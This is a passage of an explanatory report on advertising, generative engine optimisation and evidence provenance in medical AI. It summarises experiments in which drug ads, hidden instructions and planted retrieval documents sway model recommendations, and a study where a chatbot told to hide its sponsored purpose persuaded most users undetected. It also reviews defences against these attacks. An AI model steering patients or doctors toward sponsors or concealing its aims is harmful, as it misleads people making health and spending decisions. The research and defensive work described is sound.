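OpenEvidence matters most here because so many American doctors use it. It licenses journal content and, instead of charging doctors, sells advertising, including to drug companies. It says it keeps the advertising separate from its answers.

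There is a good case for this arrangement. Journal licences and computing cost money, and a tool that charged a subscription, as UpToDate does, would lose many of the doctors who need it most, such as those in small practices with no hospital library. Medical journals have printed drug advertisements beside research papers for generations, and few readers think this alone makes the papers worthless.

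Journal advertisers don't know which patient a reader has in mind, but a question to OpenEvidence may name the disease, the drugs that have already failed and the decision the doctor has to make that morning. An advertisement matched to that question could reach the doctor while they are choosing a treatment, as Practice Fusion's opioid alert did. Even if the advertisement is kept separate from the answer, it could still influence the doctor. OpenEvidence's operator also has a reason to keep its advertisers happy when it decides which sources to license or how to rank them, and outsiders can't easily check those decisions. The published check of OpenEvidence's references looked for fabricated sources. It didn't test whether answers favour advertisers, and there is no evidence that they do.

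Patients now see advertisements too. Crossman, Weng and colleagues (2026) report in *Advertising and large language models* that OpenAI began testing them in ChatGPT on 9 February 2026, for US users of its Free and Go plans. OpenAI labels the advertisements and places them apart from the answer. It says that they don't influence what ChatGPT writes and that advertisers don't receive users' conversations. Southern (2026) reports in *OpenAI Allows Some Health & Finance Ads In ChatGPT* that by August OpenAI allowed some health advertisements and had changed its rules four times since March.

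A promise to keep advertisements separate from answers depends on what text the model receives. It could fail, for example, if the software stored an advertisement shown beside the first answer as part of the conversation, because the model would then read it before answering a follow-up question. Nothing suggests that ChatGPT or OpenEvidence works this way, but a user couldn't tell from the screen.

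### Advertisements that the model reads

Researchers at the Icahn School of Medicine at Mount Sinai in New York tested what happens when a model reads a drug advertisement. Their paper, *Ad-verse Effects*, appeared in *The Lancet Digital Health* on 11 November 2026. *AI chatbot treatment recommendations are swayed by drug ads* (Shryock, 2026) reports that the researchers gave 33 cases written by physicians to 12 models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic. Each model saw a case either alone or immediately after a real, clearly labelled drug advertisement, with the same patient details and treatment choices each time.

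Across 258,559 responses, the models chose the advertised drug 35% of the time without the advertisement and 47.6% of the time with it. On balance, the advertisement switched about one in five of the responses that would otherwise have chosen another drug.

The average combines very different results for different developers. A French summary, *ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude : une publicité suffit à orienter leurs recommandations de médicaments* (2026), reports these results for the main test, in which the models chose among four drugs. The advertised drug gained more than 20 percentage points in all three of Google's Gemini models and between 3 and 18 points in OpenAI's models. Anthropic's three most advanced Claude models showed no net effect, though gains in some cases could have offset losses in others. In four combinations of model and drug, selection of the advertised drug rose from 0% to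 100%. Two of these involved dapagliflozin, a heart failure drug. The advertisement only described the product, without asking the model to recommend it.

The advertisements didn't clearly increase recommendations for unsupported supplements or plainly inferior drugs. They influenced recommendations where medical knowledge didn't settle the choice. That is reassuring about safety, but it makes the influence hard to notice, because a doctor who checks the answer against a guideline will find nothing wrong.

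The models' explanations wouldn't help much either. In free-text answers, models that chose the advertised drug repeated 52.7% of the advertisement's claims, compared with 19.4% in other answers. Only 29.9% of answers mentioned the advertisement, ranging from 5% for GPT-4.1 to 56% for Claude Opus 4.6. Most readers would therefore have seen a respectable drug recommended for a plausible reason, with no sign that the reason came from the manufacturer.

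The experiment doesn't show that the advertisements OpenAI sells today change ChatGPT's answers, because the researchers put a single advertisement directly into the text the model read. They asked one question per conversation, used model versions from February 2026, and didn't study what doctors or patients would do with the answers. The result is best read as a measure of what would happen if the separation between advertisements and answers failed, or an operator decided to do without it.

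An operator might well be tempted to have its chatbot promote sponsored products. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026), 2,012 people chose an e-book using either a search engine or a chatbot. The researchers had secretly marked a fifth of the catalogue as sponsored. People using search chose a sponsored book 22.4% of the time, close to the 20% expected by chance. When the chatbot tried to persuade them, they did so 61.2% of the time, and a "Sponsored" label made no significant difference. When the researchers also told the model to hide its purpose, fewer than 10% of people detected it. The results suggest that labels alone offer little protection, though people may resist more when choosing a drug than a free book, because their health is at stake.

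Engineers are also trying to fit advertisements more smoothly into answers. *PILA* (2026) presents one method, with an example in which someone asks how traditional Chinese medicine explains "liver qi stagnation" and the advertiser sells a liver supplement. A simpler method interrupts the explanation to mention the product. *PILA* criticises this as an abrupt pivot and proposes smoother transitions instead. The abrupt version is arguably safer for patients because it is easier to recognise as an advertisement.

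Users can partly defend themselves. *Just Ask for a Table* (2026) repeated earlier non-medical experiments in which hidden instructions told models about a sponsor. In all 12 models tested, a short request from the user removed the preference for the sponsored product, except when that product was harmful. The study identifies harmful products as the case that regulators should worry about. A doctor could try something similar by asking for every reasonable drug with its price, but would first have to suspect that the answer might be biased.

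### The cost of steering between good drugs

If all the options are medically sound, it might seem not to matter which one the model picks. It matters to whoever pays. Suppose that 1,000 patients need one of two equally good drugs, one costing $30 a month and the other $400. If advertising moved 12.6% of them to the dearer drug, as it moved the models' answers, the extra cost would be:

126 patients × $370 × 12 months = about $560,000 a year

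This would not make any patient healthier. Actual price gaps vary, and doctors wouldn't follow every recommendation, but a company needs only a small shift in prescribing for a common disease to recover what it spent on advertising.

Models already tend to favor prominent products, even when no one pays for it. *When AI Recommends a Drug, Marketing May Be Calling the Shots* (Wanjek, 2026) describes an experiment, led from Osaka Metropolitan University, in which Sato and colleagues gave five models more than 177,000 invented patient scenarios, each with a disease and an active ingredient, and asked which product to prescribe. The FDA had approved an average of 5.5 products for each ingredient, but a single product received an average of 97.5% of the models' first choices. It was usually a brand that was prominent in Google searches or had its own Wikipedia page. Replacing the real mix of prescriptions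 with the models' choices would have added $55.6 million a year to pharmacies' purchasing costs, roughly eleven times the original total. Asking for cheaper or generic products helped only somewhat.

That estimate is probably too high for the United States, where pharmacists often dispense a generic even if the prescription names the brand. They can't make that substitution when the model has picked a different active ingredient, as in the Mount Sinai experiment, so the effect of advertising that moves a doctor from one drug to another may be harder to undo. The Osaka result also doesn't prove that marketing caused the preference. Famous brand names also appear in trial reports and news stories, and a model may produce the name that appeared most often in its training data.

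A model's preference for a brand can influence patients as well as doctors, whatever the reason for it. *Curbside Chatbots* (2026), an audit of the mental health treatments that models recommend, argues that a model can become an "unwitting sales representative" for a manufacturer when people use it to learn about treatment. A patient may then arrive at the clinic asking for a brand without knowing that a cheaper version exists.

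Whether two drugs count as equally good also depends on the published record. In Turner's comparison, journal articles exaggerated the effectiveness of some antidepressants far more than others. A worse drug could look equivalent to a better one in a guideline because its maker hadn't published its failed trials and the other company had. An advertisement that steered an AI towards the worse drug would lead to worse treatment, but a researcher using the guideline as the standard would record either choice as correct.

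There is some evidence that advice from a chatbot can change what doctors prescribe. In a field experiment unrelated to advertising, *Directional AI Advice* (2026) compared the medical visits of patients who had received advice from an AI system with those of a control group. The advice tended to be cautious about medication. Doctors prescribed at least one drug in 88.8% of the control group's visits, and the share was 4.5 percentage points lower among patients who had received the advice. Advice that favored one brand could plausibly influence prescriptions through patients in the same way.

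### What drug marketers say they are doing

Companies that can't or won't buy space beside an AI system's answer can try to influence the answer itself. Marketers call this generative engine optimisation (GEO), which means writing and placing content so that AI systems mention or cite it. GEO grew out of search engine optimisation, which tries to get a web page to the top of Google's results, but it also tries to influence what the answer says.

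Marketers openly aim to steer what medical AI recommends. BriefGlance's *Pharma's $8B Blind Spot* presents GEO as a replacement for television advertising and defines it as building a strong public record so that AI systems represent a company and its products "accurately and favorably". Those two goals are often compatible. If a drug works, publishing full trial results and a readable safety label online serves both and improves the evidence for everyone else. The goals conflict when a trial fails or a side effect emerges, and the definition gives neither priority. Parke-Davis faced this conflict with gabapentin and put a favorable record ahead of an accurate one.

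Some firms already measure success by counting how often AI services mention a company. The public relations firm 5W ranks 25 drug companies by how often five AI services cite them, according to Everything PR News. 5W asked each service more than 60 questions that patients and consumers might ask, repeating each question five times. Eli Lilly received 12.5% of the citations and Novo Nordisk 11.5%. Merck came fifth, despite the success of its cancer drug Keytruda. 5W concluded that spending on consumer advertising didn't predict a company's share of citations.

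None of this shows that GEO works. Lilly and Novo Nordisk make the best-known weight-loss drugs, so consumers' questions would bring up their names even if neither company had tried to influence a chatbot. A public relations firm also stands to gain from telling drug companies that television no longer works and that they need something new. The index is good evidence that someone is selling the service and thinks share of citations is worth competing for.

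EMARKETER's *AI citations reward pharma brands with stronger consumer visibility, name recognition* reports that four in ten consumers who search with AI tools use them to research drugs. Among people who had used AI for health information, 18% said they had adjusted their medication after talking to a chatbot.

Crossman and colleagues worry about a cruder version, in which a company or clinic floods the web with flattering articles, reviews and AI-written pages until it appears to have wide support. For example, if a patient asked for the best retinal surgeon in Australia, a surgeon who had paid for hundreds of such pages might be recommended first without being any better at surgery. They present this as a risk and don't report a case. If this worked, it would be for the same reason that one-sided documents shift a retrieval system's answers, which is that the system can detect how many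 passages agree but not who paid for them.

### Brand experiments outside medicine

The most direct tests of such content come from shopping. In an experiment in *Incumbent Advantage* (Chu and Hou, 2026), three models recommended a skincare product from a list of one real brand and nine invented ones. When every product had the same price, rating and description, the models chose the real brand in all 670 trials. But raising an invented brand's customer rating by about 0.075 of a star was enough for it to win half the time.

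Chu and Hou then kept the products identical and changed only the wording for an invented brand. Claims of authority, including made-up clinical evidence, raised the brand's success rate from about 4% to 73.3%, and customer testimonials raised it to 50.7%. Ordinary sales pressure, such as warnings that stock was running out, left it at 13% or less. Wording that looked like evidence therefore had far more effect than wording that looked like advertising. This is worrying for medicine, where the most effective marketing has usually looked like a journal article.

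Authority claims won 99% of the time with Gemini 3 Flash, 69% with GPT-4o-mini and 55% with Claude Sonnet. With more aggressive claims, the figure rose to 92.5% for GPT-4o-mini but fell to 8.8% for Claude.

The effect also shrank as more brands made authority claims. When one invented brand made them, the real brand's share of recommendations fell from 100% to 19.8%. Its share was 55% when three did and 93.8% when all nine did, because the claims no longer distinguished any brand. Yet brands that made no claims while others did received no recommendations. If drug marketing worked like this, every company would have to pay for GEO, and the best-known brand would still get most of the recommendations. However, Chu and Hou's models had only a few lines of text about the products. For a common drug, a model has been trained on thousands of documents, and one flattering page would have to outweigh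 all of them. A new drug with few independent studies is closer to the skincare case.

*The Injection Paradox* (Paeng, 2026) cites a Microsoft report from February 2026 that 31 companies in 14 industries had tried to bias AI assistants with hidden instructions in links. Paeng tested instructions of this kind by changing one document in a collection of 40 about wireless earbuds. The changed document was one of four about a little-known brand. The table gives the percentage of trials in which a model put that brand's earbuds in its top two.

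| Model | Original document | With an explicit instruction to the model | With persuasive wording only |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 17 | 40 | 24 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 14 | 12 | 37 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 26 | 8 | 70 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 54 | 8 | 66 |

The instruction helped the brand with GPT-4o-mini and badly hurt it with the two larger Claude models. In a version that combined the instruction with persuasive wording and other changes, Opus never put the brand in its top two in 50 trials. When Paeng removed the document, Opus put the brand in its top two 28% of the time, so the instruction had also led Opus to discount three honest documents about the same brand. Paeng notes that a company could exploit this by making a rival's documents look manipulated.

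Persuasive wording without an instruction, by contrast, raised the brand's rate in every model, although the increases for GPT-4o-mini and Opus could be chance. Sonnet's rate rose from 26% to 70%. Sonnet 4.6 was also one of the three Claude models in which a labelled drug advertisement had no net effect. A model that isn't swayed by an obvious advertisement may still be swayed by the same message in an ordinary review, although this experiment tested earbuds rather than drugs and the two experiments differed in other ways.

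### What researchers have found in health chatbots

Nearly all of this evidence shows what models do when a researcher supplies the promotion. Wójcik and colleagues, in an article published in October 2026, looked for studies showing commercial steering in health chatbots that people use. They found two that examined the commercial side of the answers, and neither demonstrated systematic steering. One found that chatbots repeatedly chose branded medicines but didn't test whether commercial interests were the reason. The other found a chatbot's answers about GLP-1 drugs, which include the new weight-loss injections, more objective and less commercial than ordinary search results.

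That second result deserves some weight because the realistic alternative to a chatbot is often a page of search results full of advertisements, but it covers only one family of models and 17 questions. Wójcik and colleagues call their article a work of theory, not a systematic review, and they didn't search several large databases. Some of them work for LUX MED, a healthcare company. Their search ended in July 2026, before the Osaka and Mount Sinai results appeared, but neither would overturn the conclusion. The Osaka team found a preference for brands but didn't show that anyone had paid for it, and the Mount Sinai team supplied the advertisements itself.

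No one has proven that steering happens in today's health chatbots. But there are only two relevant studies, so the lack of proof is weak evidence that steering is rare.

Studies that compare only chatbots' text may also miss some steering. Wójcik and colleagues imagine two chatbots that advise a patient to see a clinician in the same words, but one adds a button that books an appointment at a clinic its owner runs and leaves other clinics to a separate search. The same could happen with drugs if a chatbot named four treatments and offered a price and a purchase link for only one. This kind of link isn't necessarily improper, since easy booking may help a patient get care sooner, but an auditor would need to record the buttons, links and defaults as well as the words.

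The Mount Sinai team recommends that developers and health systems run the same cases with and without promotional content and look for changes. The company that runs a system can do this easily, but it is close to impossible for outsiders because they can't switch the advertising off. They can at least track answers over time. *Curbside Chatbots* argues for starting such audits before GEO matures and companies withdraw today's models, because later answers will otherwise have no baseline. If a drug's share of recommendations rose sharply in a year with no new trial or guideline change, that would be a good reason to investigate.

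### Which rules apply?

The law is clearest about advertisements beside an answer. Harvard Health's *Do not get sold on drug advertising* explains that only the United States and New Zealand let companies advertise prescription drugs directly to consumers. In the United States, an advertisement that names a drug and its use must give a balanced account of benefits and risks. Public Citizen's *Citizen Petition to Ban Direct-To-Consumer (DTC) Advertising of Human Prescription Drugs* cites the main provisions, section 502(n) of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act and the FDA's regulations under it. These duties should still apply when the advertisement appears next to a chatbot's answer.

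Promotional text that a model reads is harder to classify. Section 502(n) covers advertisements that a manufacturer, packer or distributor has "issued or caused to be issued". Suppose a model reads a manufacturer's lawful, balanced advertisement and then writes a recommendation that repeats the benefits and omits the risks. If the manufacturer paid for its text to reach the model, there is a fair argument that it caused the recommendation to be issued. That argument is much weaker if the text reached the model by accident, and the model's developer isn't a drug manufacturer.

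Warnings can certainly get lost between the source and the answer. Resolver, a vendor that studied how three models handle approved drug information, says the models' answers repeatedly separated safety warnings from the claims they qualified, or left the warnings out. Resolver has an interest in alarming the drug marketers it writes for, but it describes the same problem as the dexamethasone example.

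GEO exposes an older gap in advertising regulation. Drug Topics (2025) quotes researchers who found in *JAMA* that the FDA and the Federal Trade Commission, which polices deceptive advertising, have concentrated on paid advertisements and applied their rules only to a limited extent to promotional posts by ordinary users. A company is responsible for its own website, but usually not for a patient's enthusiastic post or an academic's review article unless it was behind them, and the Wyeth case shows how long a company's involvement can stay hidden. A chatbot that combines all three kinds of source in one paragraph also removes the clues a reader might have used to tell them apart.

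Kickback law regulates the payment rather than the message. The federal Anti-Kickback Statute makes it a crime to knowingly pay or accept money for recommending a drug that a federal program such as Medicare pays for. If a drug company paid a developer to make its model prefer a product, prosecutors could treat this much like the Practice Fusion case, and using a language model to give the answers would be no defence. A flat fee for a clearly labelled advertisement is much easier to defend. Cases between these two are uncertain, such as when the advertiser pays according to how many prescriptions follow, or when the operator knows that its model receives the advertisements as input and does nothing about it. Prosecutors would have to prove intent, for which they had the companies' emails in the Practice Fusion case. The statute also doesn't cover drugs paid for entirely by private insurers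 or patients.

Enforcement is even harder across borders. The European Union bans advertising of prescription drugs to consumers, and KFF Health News recalls the EU's anger when an Instagram post by Lady Gaga promoting a migraine drug was visible there. A chatbot could spread such promotion less visibly, by using a promotional page that is legal in the United States to answer a patient in France. Crossman and colleagues note a similar problem in Britain, where the rules restrict claims that one healthcare provider is better than an identifiable rival. A patient can still ask a chatbot for such a comparison, and the clinic with the most flattering web pages may come out ahead. Crossman and colleagues warn that it may be impossible to prove that a clinic wrote its pages for that purpose.

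## Can records of origin and source filters keep bad evidence out?

A document's provenance is the record of who wrote it, who paid for it and what has happened to it since publication. Recording this is much easier than proving why someone published the document, which may be impossible. An AI system could use provenance to decide which documents to search and how far to trust each one. Provenance helps against invented studies and can alert a reader to a sponsor that has disclosed its role, but it doesn't help when the disclosure is false, and it can't reveal a trial that nobody published.

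### What would a useful record hold?

The historical cases suggest which fields a provenance record needs.

| Field | What it would help to catch | Machine-readable today? |
|---|---|---|
| Authors and writers | Reviews drafted by a company | Authors yes, other writers no |
| Funder | Trials paid for by the drug's maker | Yes, if the publisher supplies it |
| Payments to authors | Opioid articles by Purdue's consultants | Partly, in a voluntary PubMed field |
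| Trial registration number | Outcomes changed after the trial began | Yes, if the publisher supplies it |
| Version and date | Guidance that has gone out of date | Dates yes, versions unevenly |
| Licence | Papers the system knows only from abstracts | Yes, if the publisher supplies it |
| Retraction status | Withdrawn papers | Yes, in Retraction Watch's database |

The registration number may be the most useful of these, because it links a paper to the plan its authors filed before they had results. It also shows when several papers describe the same trial, so readers don't mistake them for independent confirmation. However, according to *Recognizing Study Lineage Is Not Enough* (2026), models give too much weight to repeated reports of one trial even when they recognise the shared origin. Software could get around this by grouping the reports before the model reads them.

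### How complete are the conflict-of-interest data?

Journals must give PubMed an article's title and publisher, but the conflict-of-interest statement is optional. PubMed has shown these statements below the abstract since March 2017. *Adoption of the voluntary conflict of interest statement on PubMed* (Rogus, Ross and Lurie, 2024) found that the share of articles with a statement rose from 9.0% in 2016 to 43.0% in 2021. Some journals added statements to their 2016 articles retroactively. In 2021, only a third of journals supplied any statements.

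Those figures include statements declaring no conflicts. To see how many real conflicts reach PubMed, Rogus and colleagues searched 3,888 articles that 40 leading journals published in 2021 and 2022. In 1,174 of them, the authors disclosed a financial tie to the subject. PubMed carried a statement for 743 of these (63%).

The result depended heavily on the journal. The *British Medical Journal* sent PubMed a statement for all 11 of its articles with disclosed ties, while the *New England Journal of Medicine* did so for only one of 37. Among articles with disclosed ties, statements reached PubMed for 84% of original studies but only 53% of reviews, the format Wyeth favored. Ties that authors mentioned only in the acknowledgements or funding section never reached PubMed.

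A system that read a blank field as "no conflict" would therefore have misjudged 431 papers whose authors had disclosed their ties. These figures are about five years old and may have improved, but it is still safer for software to treat a blank as unknown and check the paper itself.

### Extracting industry ties from the paper

In *A large language model-based tool for identifying relationships to industry in research*, DeBono, Amar and colleagues (2025) tested InfluenceMapper, a tool that reads the funding statement, acknowledgements and declarations at the end of an article, lists every organisation named there, and classifies each one's tie to the study or to an author. It uses a small OpenAI model trained further on 7,861 annotated papers. The team ran it on 2,046 studies from the World Health Organization's reviews of whether benzene, cobalt and the sweetener aspartame cause cancer.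 People then picked out the organisations connected to industry and checked each tie the tool had reported.

The table gives the percentage of reported ties that were correct.

| Type of tie | Benzene | Cobalt | Aspartame |
|---|---|---|---|
| Industry funded the study | 100 | 100 | 98 |
| Industry supplied data or materials | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Author was a paid consultant | 100 | 100 | 87 |
| Author held a job, board seat or shares | 100 | 100 | 98 |
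| Author received a research grant | 83 | 59 | 54 |

The tool almost always identified a study's funders correctly, but it was often wrong about grants to individual authors. A false report about an author's grants could damage their reputation, so a person would need to check it.

The team didn't measure how many ties the tool missed, but it probably missed some, because the software that read the PDFs failed to extract an employer for about half of the authors. People also had to decide which organisations belonged to industry, since language models did this poorly. This is hard to judge from a name like the Benzene Health Research Consortium, which doesn't show who pays for it. DeBono and colleagues want journals to put all funding and conflicts in the public data for each paper, even when the paper itself is behind a paywall. That would make much of this work unnecessary.

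### Restricting the corpus

The simplest filter is a list of approved sources. A system that searches only licensed journals can't retrieve a supplement seller's blog, and it would have excluded the two blog posts and two preprints that introduced bixonimania. But it could still have retrieved the *Cureus* article that cited them.

Some developers label sources instead of excluding them. *Quark Medical Alignment* (2026) describes a medical model that receives each passage with its source's name, date and authority level. Guidelines and textbooks get the top level, and training rewards the model for citing the right sources. *CLEAR* (2026) describes a system that writes one answer from its model's memory, one from a local collection and one from a live search. The system records where each answer came from, along with an assessment of the quality of the live-search sources.

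A source's authority level usually reflects its type, and companies have often got their messages into the most respected types. Advice from 2014 for clinicians who care for homeless people included ruling out "pseudoaddiction", an idea that nobody had tested on patients. A system that ranks guidelines first would have ranked that advice highly.

Closed lists also exclude good evidence, including new findings and local data. The dexamethasone result came out in mid-June 2020, but the World Health Organization and NICE didn't publish their steroid guidelines until early September. A tool restricted to those guidelines would have lacked the best available treatment advice for eleven weeks of the COVID-19 pandemic. A hospital's own figures on which infections resist which antibiotics may never appear in a journal, but they can matter more to its patients than a trial done abroad.

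The loss of dissenting evidence is the most awkward effect of source filters, because that evidence can reveal which research is corrupted. A corpus limited to peer-reviewed journals would include the 2001 article on Study 329 but exclude the FDA reviews that exposed problems in the antidepressant literature. It would get corrections only after a journal published them, which took 14 years for Study 329. A better arrangement is to search approved sources first, include regulators' files among them, and let users extend the search to other, clearly labeled documents.

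### Tracing answers to passages

Once a system has chosen its documents, it can link each statement in its answer to the passage that supports it. *MedCite* (2025) presents a system that does this by both retrieving sources before the model writes and finding citations for the finished text. These links are useful only if the passage supports the statement. *Evaluating Medical LLMs by Levels of Autonomy* (2025) summarises audits in which medical models often cited papers that were only loosely relevant or didn't fully support the claim.

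Good tracing helps a reader catch a model that distorts its source. If an answer linked the claim that addiction is rare to Porter and Jick's 1980 letter, a doctor who followed the link would find five sentences about hospital patients. Tracing helps much less when the source itself is misleading, because an answer that accurately repeated one of Wyeth's reviews would pass the check.

### Detecting inserted documents

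Other filters scan documents for text planted to manipulate the system. They run before the model answers, whereas Alber's knowledge graph checks the finished answer.

In *RAGPart & RAGMask*, Pathmanathan, Panaitescu-Liess and colleagues (2025) tested two such filters on general-knowledge and financial questions. One splits each document into fragments and averages the numbers that represent them, so that a short planted stretch has less influence on the search. The other hides parts of a document in turn to see whether its match with the question depends too much on a few words. Both made attacks less successful but also made the search slightly worse at finding the right documents. Neither can stop a passage that is relevant but false, because it can match the question as well as a true one. Pathmanathan and colleagues give the example of a document stating that the capital of France is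 Berlin.

*TRIS* (Bin Munir, Ononto and colleagues, 2026) combines three checks. The first compares the retrieved documents using a second search model and keeps the largest group of similar ones. The second looks for signs that someone assembled a document for the search engine. By default, the third runs only when the first two disagree. In this check, a language model answers the question from memory, then drops documents that strongly contradict its answer unless they contain evidence of a genuine update. The team planted five false passages for each of 100 questions from three general-knowledge sets.

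| Question set | Attack success, no filter | Attack success, filtered | Correct answers, no attack | Correct answers, attacked and filtered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 67% | 3% | 76% | 74% |
| HotpotQA | 87% | 14% | 74% | 58% |
| MS MARCO | 64% | 4% | 82% | 76% |

The filter reduced accuracy most on HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from several documents. It was also weaker against attackers who knew about it and adapted. These attackers succeeded 32% of the time on Natural Questions, or 15% when the third check ran on every question. Running the check on every question added at least 16 seconds to each answer.

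The third check is risky in medicine, where doctors look things up partly because knowledge changes. A model that had learned the published view of antidepressants might reject the FDA's less favorable figures because they contradict that view. Bin Munir and colleagues found that this check sometimes discards sound passages whose wording differs from the model's own answer.

Kumar, Nielson and colleagues (2026), in *RAGuard*, used a different test. Their system answers the question with all five retrieved documents, then answers it again five times, leaving out a different document each time. Each document gets a score:

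score = (1 − similarity of the answers with and without it) + 0.5 × fall in the model's uncertainty when it is left out

The filter removes the document with the highest score before the system gives its final answer. When a tenth of the Natural Questions data was false, the filter cut the success rate of attacks from 10.1% to zero among questions open to attack. With a search model trained to resist planted text, it reduced the share of questions with the right document in the top five only from 31.9% to 31.4%. When 30% of the data was false, that share fell from 31.8% to 27.4%. Each experiment had only 33 to 190 questions open to attack, so zero successes doesn't mean the system is immune.

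The filter has a serious weakness, which Kumar and colleagues acknowledge. If two planted documents make the same false claim, removing either one leaves the answer unchanged, so neither gets a high score. The filter can also remove an honest document that contains something the others lack. Suppose four retrieved reviews repeat a company's message and the fifth document is a trial that contradicts them. Removing the trial could change the answer most, in which case the filter would discard the best evidence.

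None of these three teams tested its complete defence on medical questions. Kumar and colleagues came closest. They used a medical collection to measure the damage from false documents and to train classifiers to detect them, but they hadn't finished testing with the defence in place. *ShieldRAG* (2026), which proposes a newer defence, reports that planted documents are still hard to detect by comparing them with clean ones. A sponsored review should be even harder to detect, because it was written for human readers and has none of the oddities these filters are designed to catch.

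### Which corrupted evidence would provenance catch?

Records of origin work best against fabrication. For example, the hoax paper on bixonimania described a randomised trial. A rule that such trials must have a matching registry entry would have kept it out, unless the team had also registered a fake trial. The rule would also exclude many genuine trials from before registration became normal, so it suits new preprints better than old journal articles.

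Records of origin also help with company trials whose sponsors disclose their role. A funder field can show that the drug's maker paid for the trial, and the system can use the registration number to look up the outcomes the researchers declared in advance. If a trial like those of gabapentin were run today, comparing the declared outcomes with the published ones could reveal that the primary outcome had been changed. Company funding alone isn't enough reason to discard a trial.

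This approach fails on ghostwritten articles because their records are complete but wrong. For one of Wyeth's reviews, software would have found an academic author, a peer-reviewed journal and probably no payment to the author, and might have trusted the article more because of them. A digital signature wouldn't help, because it can prove that a file hasn't changed since publication but not who drafted it. InfluenceMapper has a category for companies that wrote the study, and it found no such disclosure in any of the 2,046 papers. Perhaps no company wrote any of them, or perhaps some did and didn't disclose it.

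Later discoveries can correct a paper's record of origin if someone adds them. Anyone maintaining a provenance database could have added a note about Monsanto's emails to the glyphosate review's entry in 2017, eight years before the journal retracted it. The database would need clear rules on what counts as evidence, or rivals could use it to smear each other's papers.

Records of origin can't help with unpublished trials, because there is no document to attach a record to. All 51 published antidepressant trials in Turner's 2008 comparison could have had perfect records, and a model would still have had no information about the other 23. Only a list of trials, such as a registry, can show that those trials exist.

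### What do regulators require?

US law exempts some software for doctors from regulation as a medical device if it meets four conditions that Congress set in 2016. The FDA explains how it interprets them in *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), which it revised on 6 January and reissued on 29 January. The guidance isn't legally binding, but companies use it to judge whether they need the FDA's permission to sell a product.

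One condition concerns the information the software uses. The FDA accepts peer-reviewed studies, clinical guidelines and information that is "similarly" verified as accurate, reliable, "not omitting material information" and supported by evidence. The standard is good, but the word "similarly" implies that peer-reviewed studies already meet it. The peer-reviewed article on Study 329 did not meet it, because it left out a great deal.

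Another condition is that doctors must be able to review the basis for a recommendation themselves. The FDA recommends identifying the sources, such as a guideline with its date or version, and describing the quality of the data. In one of its examples, software ranks cancer drugs using a database of studies. The doctor should see the full reports, how the developer selected the studies, and a summary of each study's size, outcomes, randomisation and comparison group. The example doesn't include who paid for the study. The guidance also doesn't cover the labelling rules for decision support that a drug company distributes, directly or through someone else, so it doesn't settle what a sponsored alert like Practice Fusion's would have to disclose.

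Relying on unfamiliar sources can bring a product back under FDA oversight. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) gives the example of software that turns a radiologist's findings into a proposed diagnosis. The FDA may choose not to enforce its device rules against such a tool, but only if the tool relies on "well-understood and accepted sources". Software that gives recommendations to patients doesn't qualify for the exemption, although other FDA policies relax oversight of some low-risk products.

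The FDA is still deciding how to handle generative AI that does count as a device. The FDA (2026) published a discussion paper on 18 August 2026 and asked for comments. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) describes its central proposal, which is to judge risk by how independently a device acts and how much harm a wrong output could do. Hundreds of comments had arrived by early November, according to Reuter (2026), in *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?*

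The European Union's AI Act is more demanding about data. Article 10 requires developers of high-risk systems to document where their training data came from and to examine it for biases that could affect people's health. The data must also be as complete and free of errors as possible for the system's purpose. Article 10 covers the data used to train, validate and test a system, so it's unclear whether it extends to documents that the system retrieves later. Article 15 requires protection against data poisoning.

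These duties don't apply yet. An amending regulation that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed them (Cooley, *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines, introduces new rules*). The new dates are 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems and 2 August 2028 for AI built into products covered by EU safety law (European Parliament, *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence*, 2026). Most AI-enabled medical devices fall under the later date, according to Arthur Cox's *Medtech Regulatory and Compliance*.

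The full duties may not apply even from that date. A separate reform of the EU's medical device law would make the device rules the main framework for medical AI (Taylor Wessing, *AI-enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high risk*, 2026). The European Parliament's health committee voted on its position on 3 December 2026. TÜV-Verband, which represents German testing and certification companies, warned the same day that exempting devices from the AI Act could create new risks for patients.

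## Can grading the quality of evidence correct the bias?

A provenance record can show who wrote a study and who paid for it, but not how much to trust a conclusion based on several studies. Guideline panels usually use GRADE to judge that. Grading can't correct a skewed estimate, because it changes only the stated confidence in the estimate. Readers can learn from a grade that the estimate may be wrong, but only if the graders know which trials are missing. Several medical AI systems already grade evidence, mostly by ranking documents by study type, which doesn't alert readers that missing trials may have skewed an estimate.

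### How GRADE works

Reviewers start with a question that names the patients, the treatment, the comparator and one outcome, such as death within 28 days. They gather every study they can find on that outcome and rate the certainty of the whole set as high, moderate, low or very low. As Guyatt, Wang and colleagues (2025) explain in *Core GRADE 4*, randomised trials start at high and non-randomised studies at low. Reviewers then look for five problems, each of which usually lowers the rating by one level, or by two if it is severe.

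| Reason for rating down | The problem | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Risk of bias | Faults in how researchers ran the studies | The COVID-19 schools trial, which lacked many staff test results |
| Inconsistency | Results differ by more than chance would explain | Oseltamivir and pneumonia, where the benefit vanished in trials with a detailed diagnostic form |
| Indirectness | The studies don't match the question | Porter and Jick's hospital patients, if the question is about taking opioids at home |
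| Imprecision | Too little data to rule out very different effects | Dexamethasone in patients breathing unaided, where the data fit a slight benefit or a serious harm |
| Publication bias | Studies are missing because of what they found | Antidepressant trials that only the FDA had seen |

Reviewers can also raise the rating of non-randomised evidence if the effect is very large, if higher doses produce larger effects, or if the likely biases would have hidden the effect rather than created it. *Mitral Valve Prolapse and Anxiety Disorders*, a September 2026 review, started its rating at low because most of its studies were observational, then considered all five problems and all three reasons for raising the rating.

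The rating applies to the body of evidence as a whole, not to any single paper in it. A flawless trial can be part of a low-certainty body of evidence because the trial is small or because other good trials contradict it. Guyatt and colleagues have reviewers classify each study as having a low or high risk of bias, then decide whether to lower the rating based on how much weight the high-risk studies carry and whether their results differ from the rest. If weak and strong trials agree, there is less reason to worry about the weak ones, so a flawed trial may not lower the rating.

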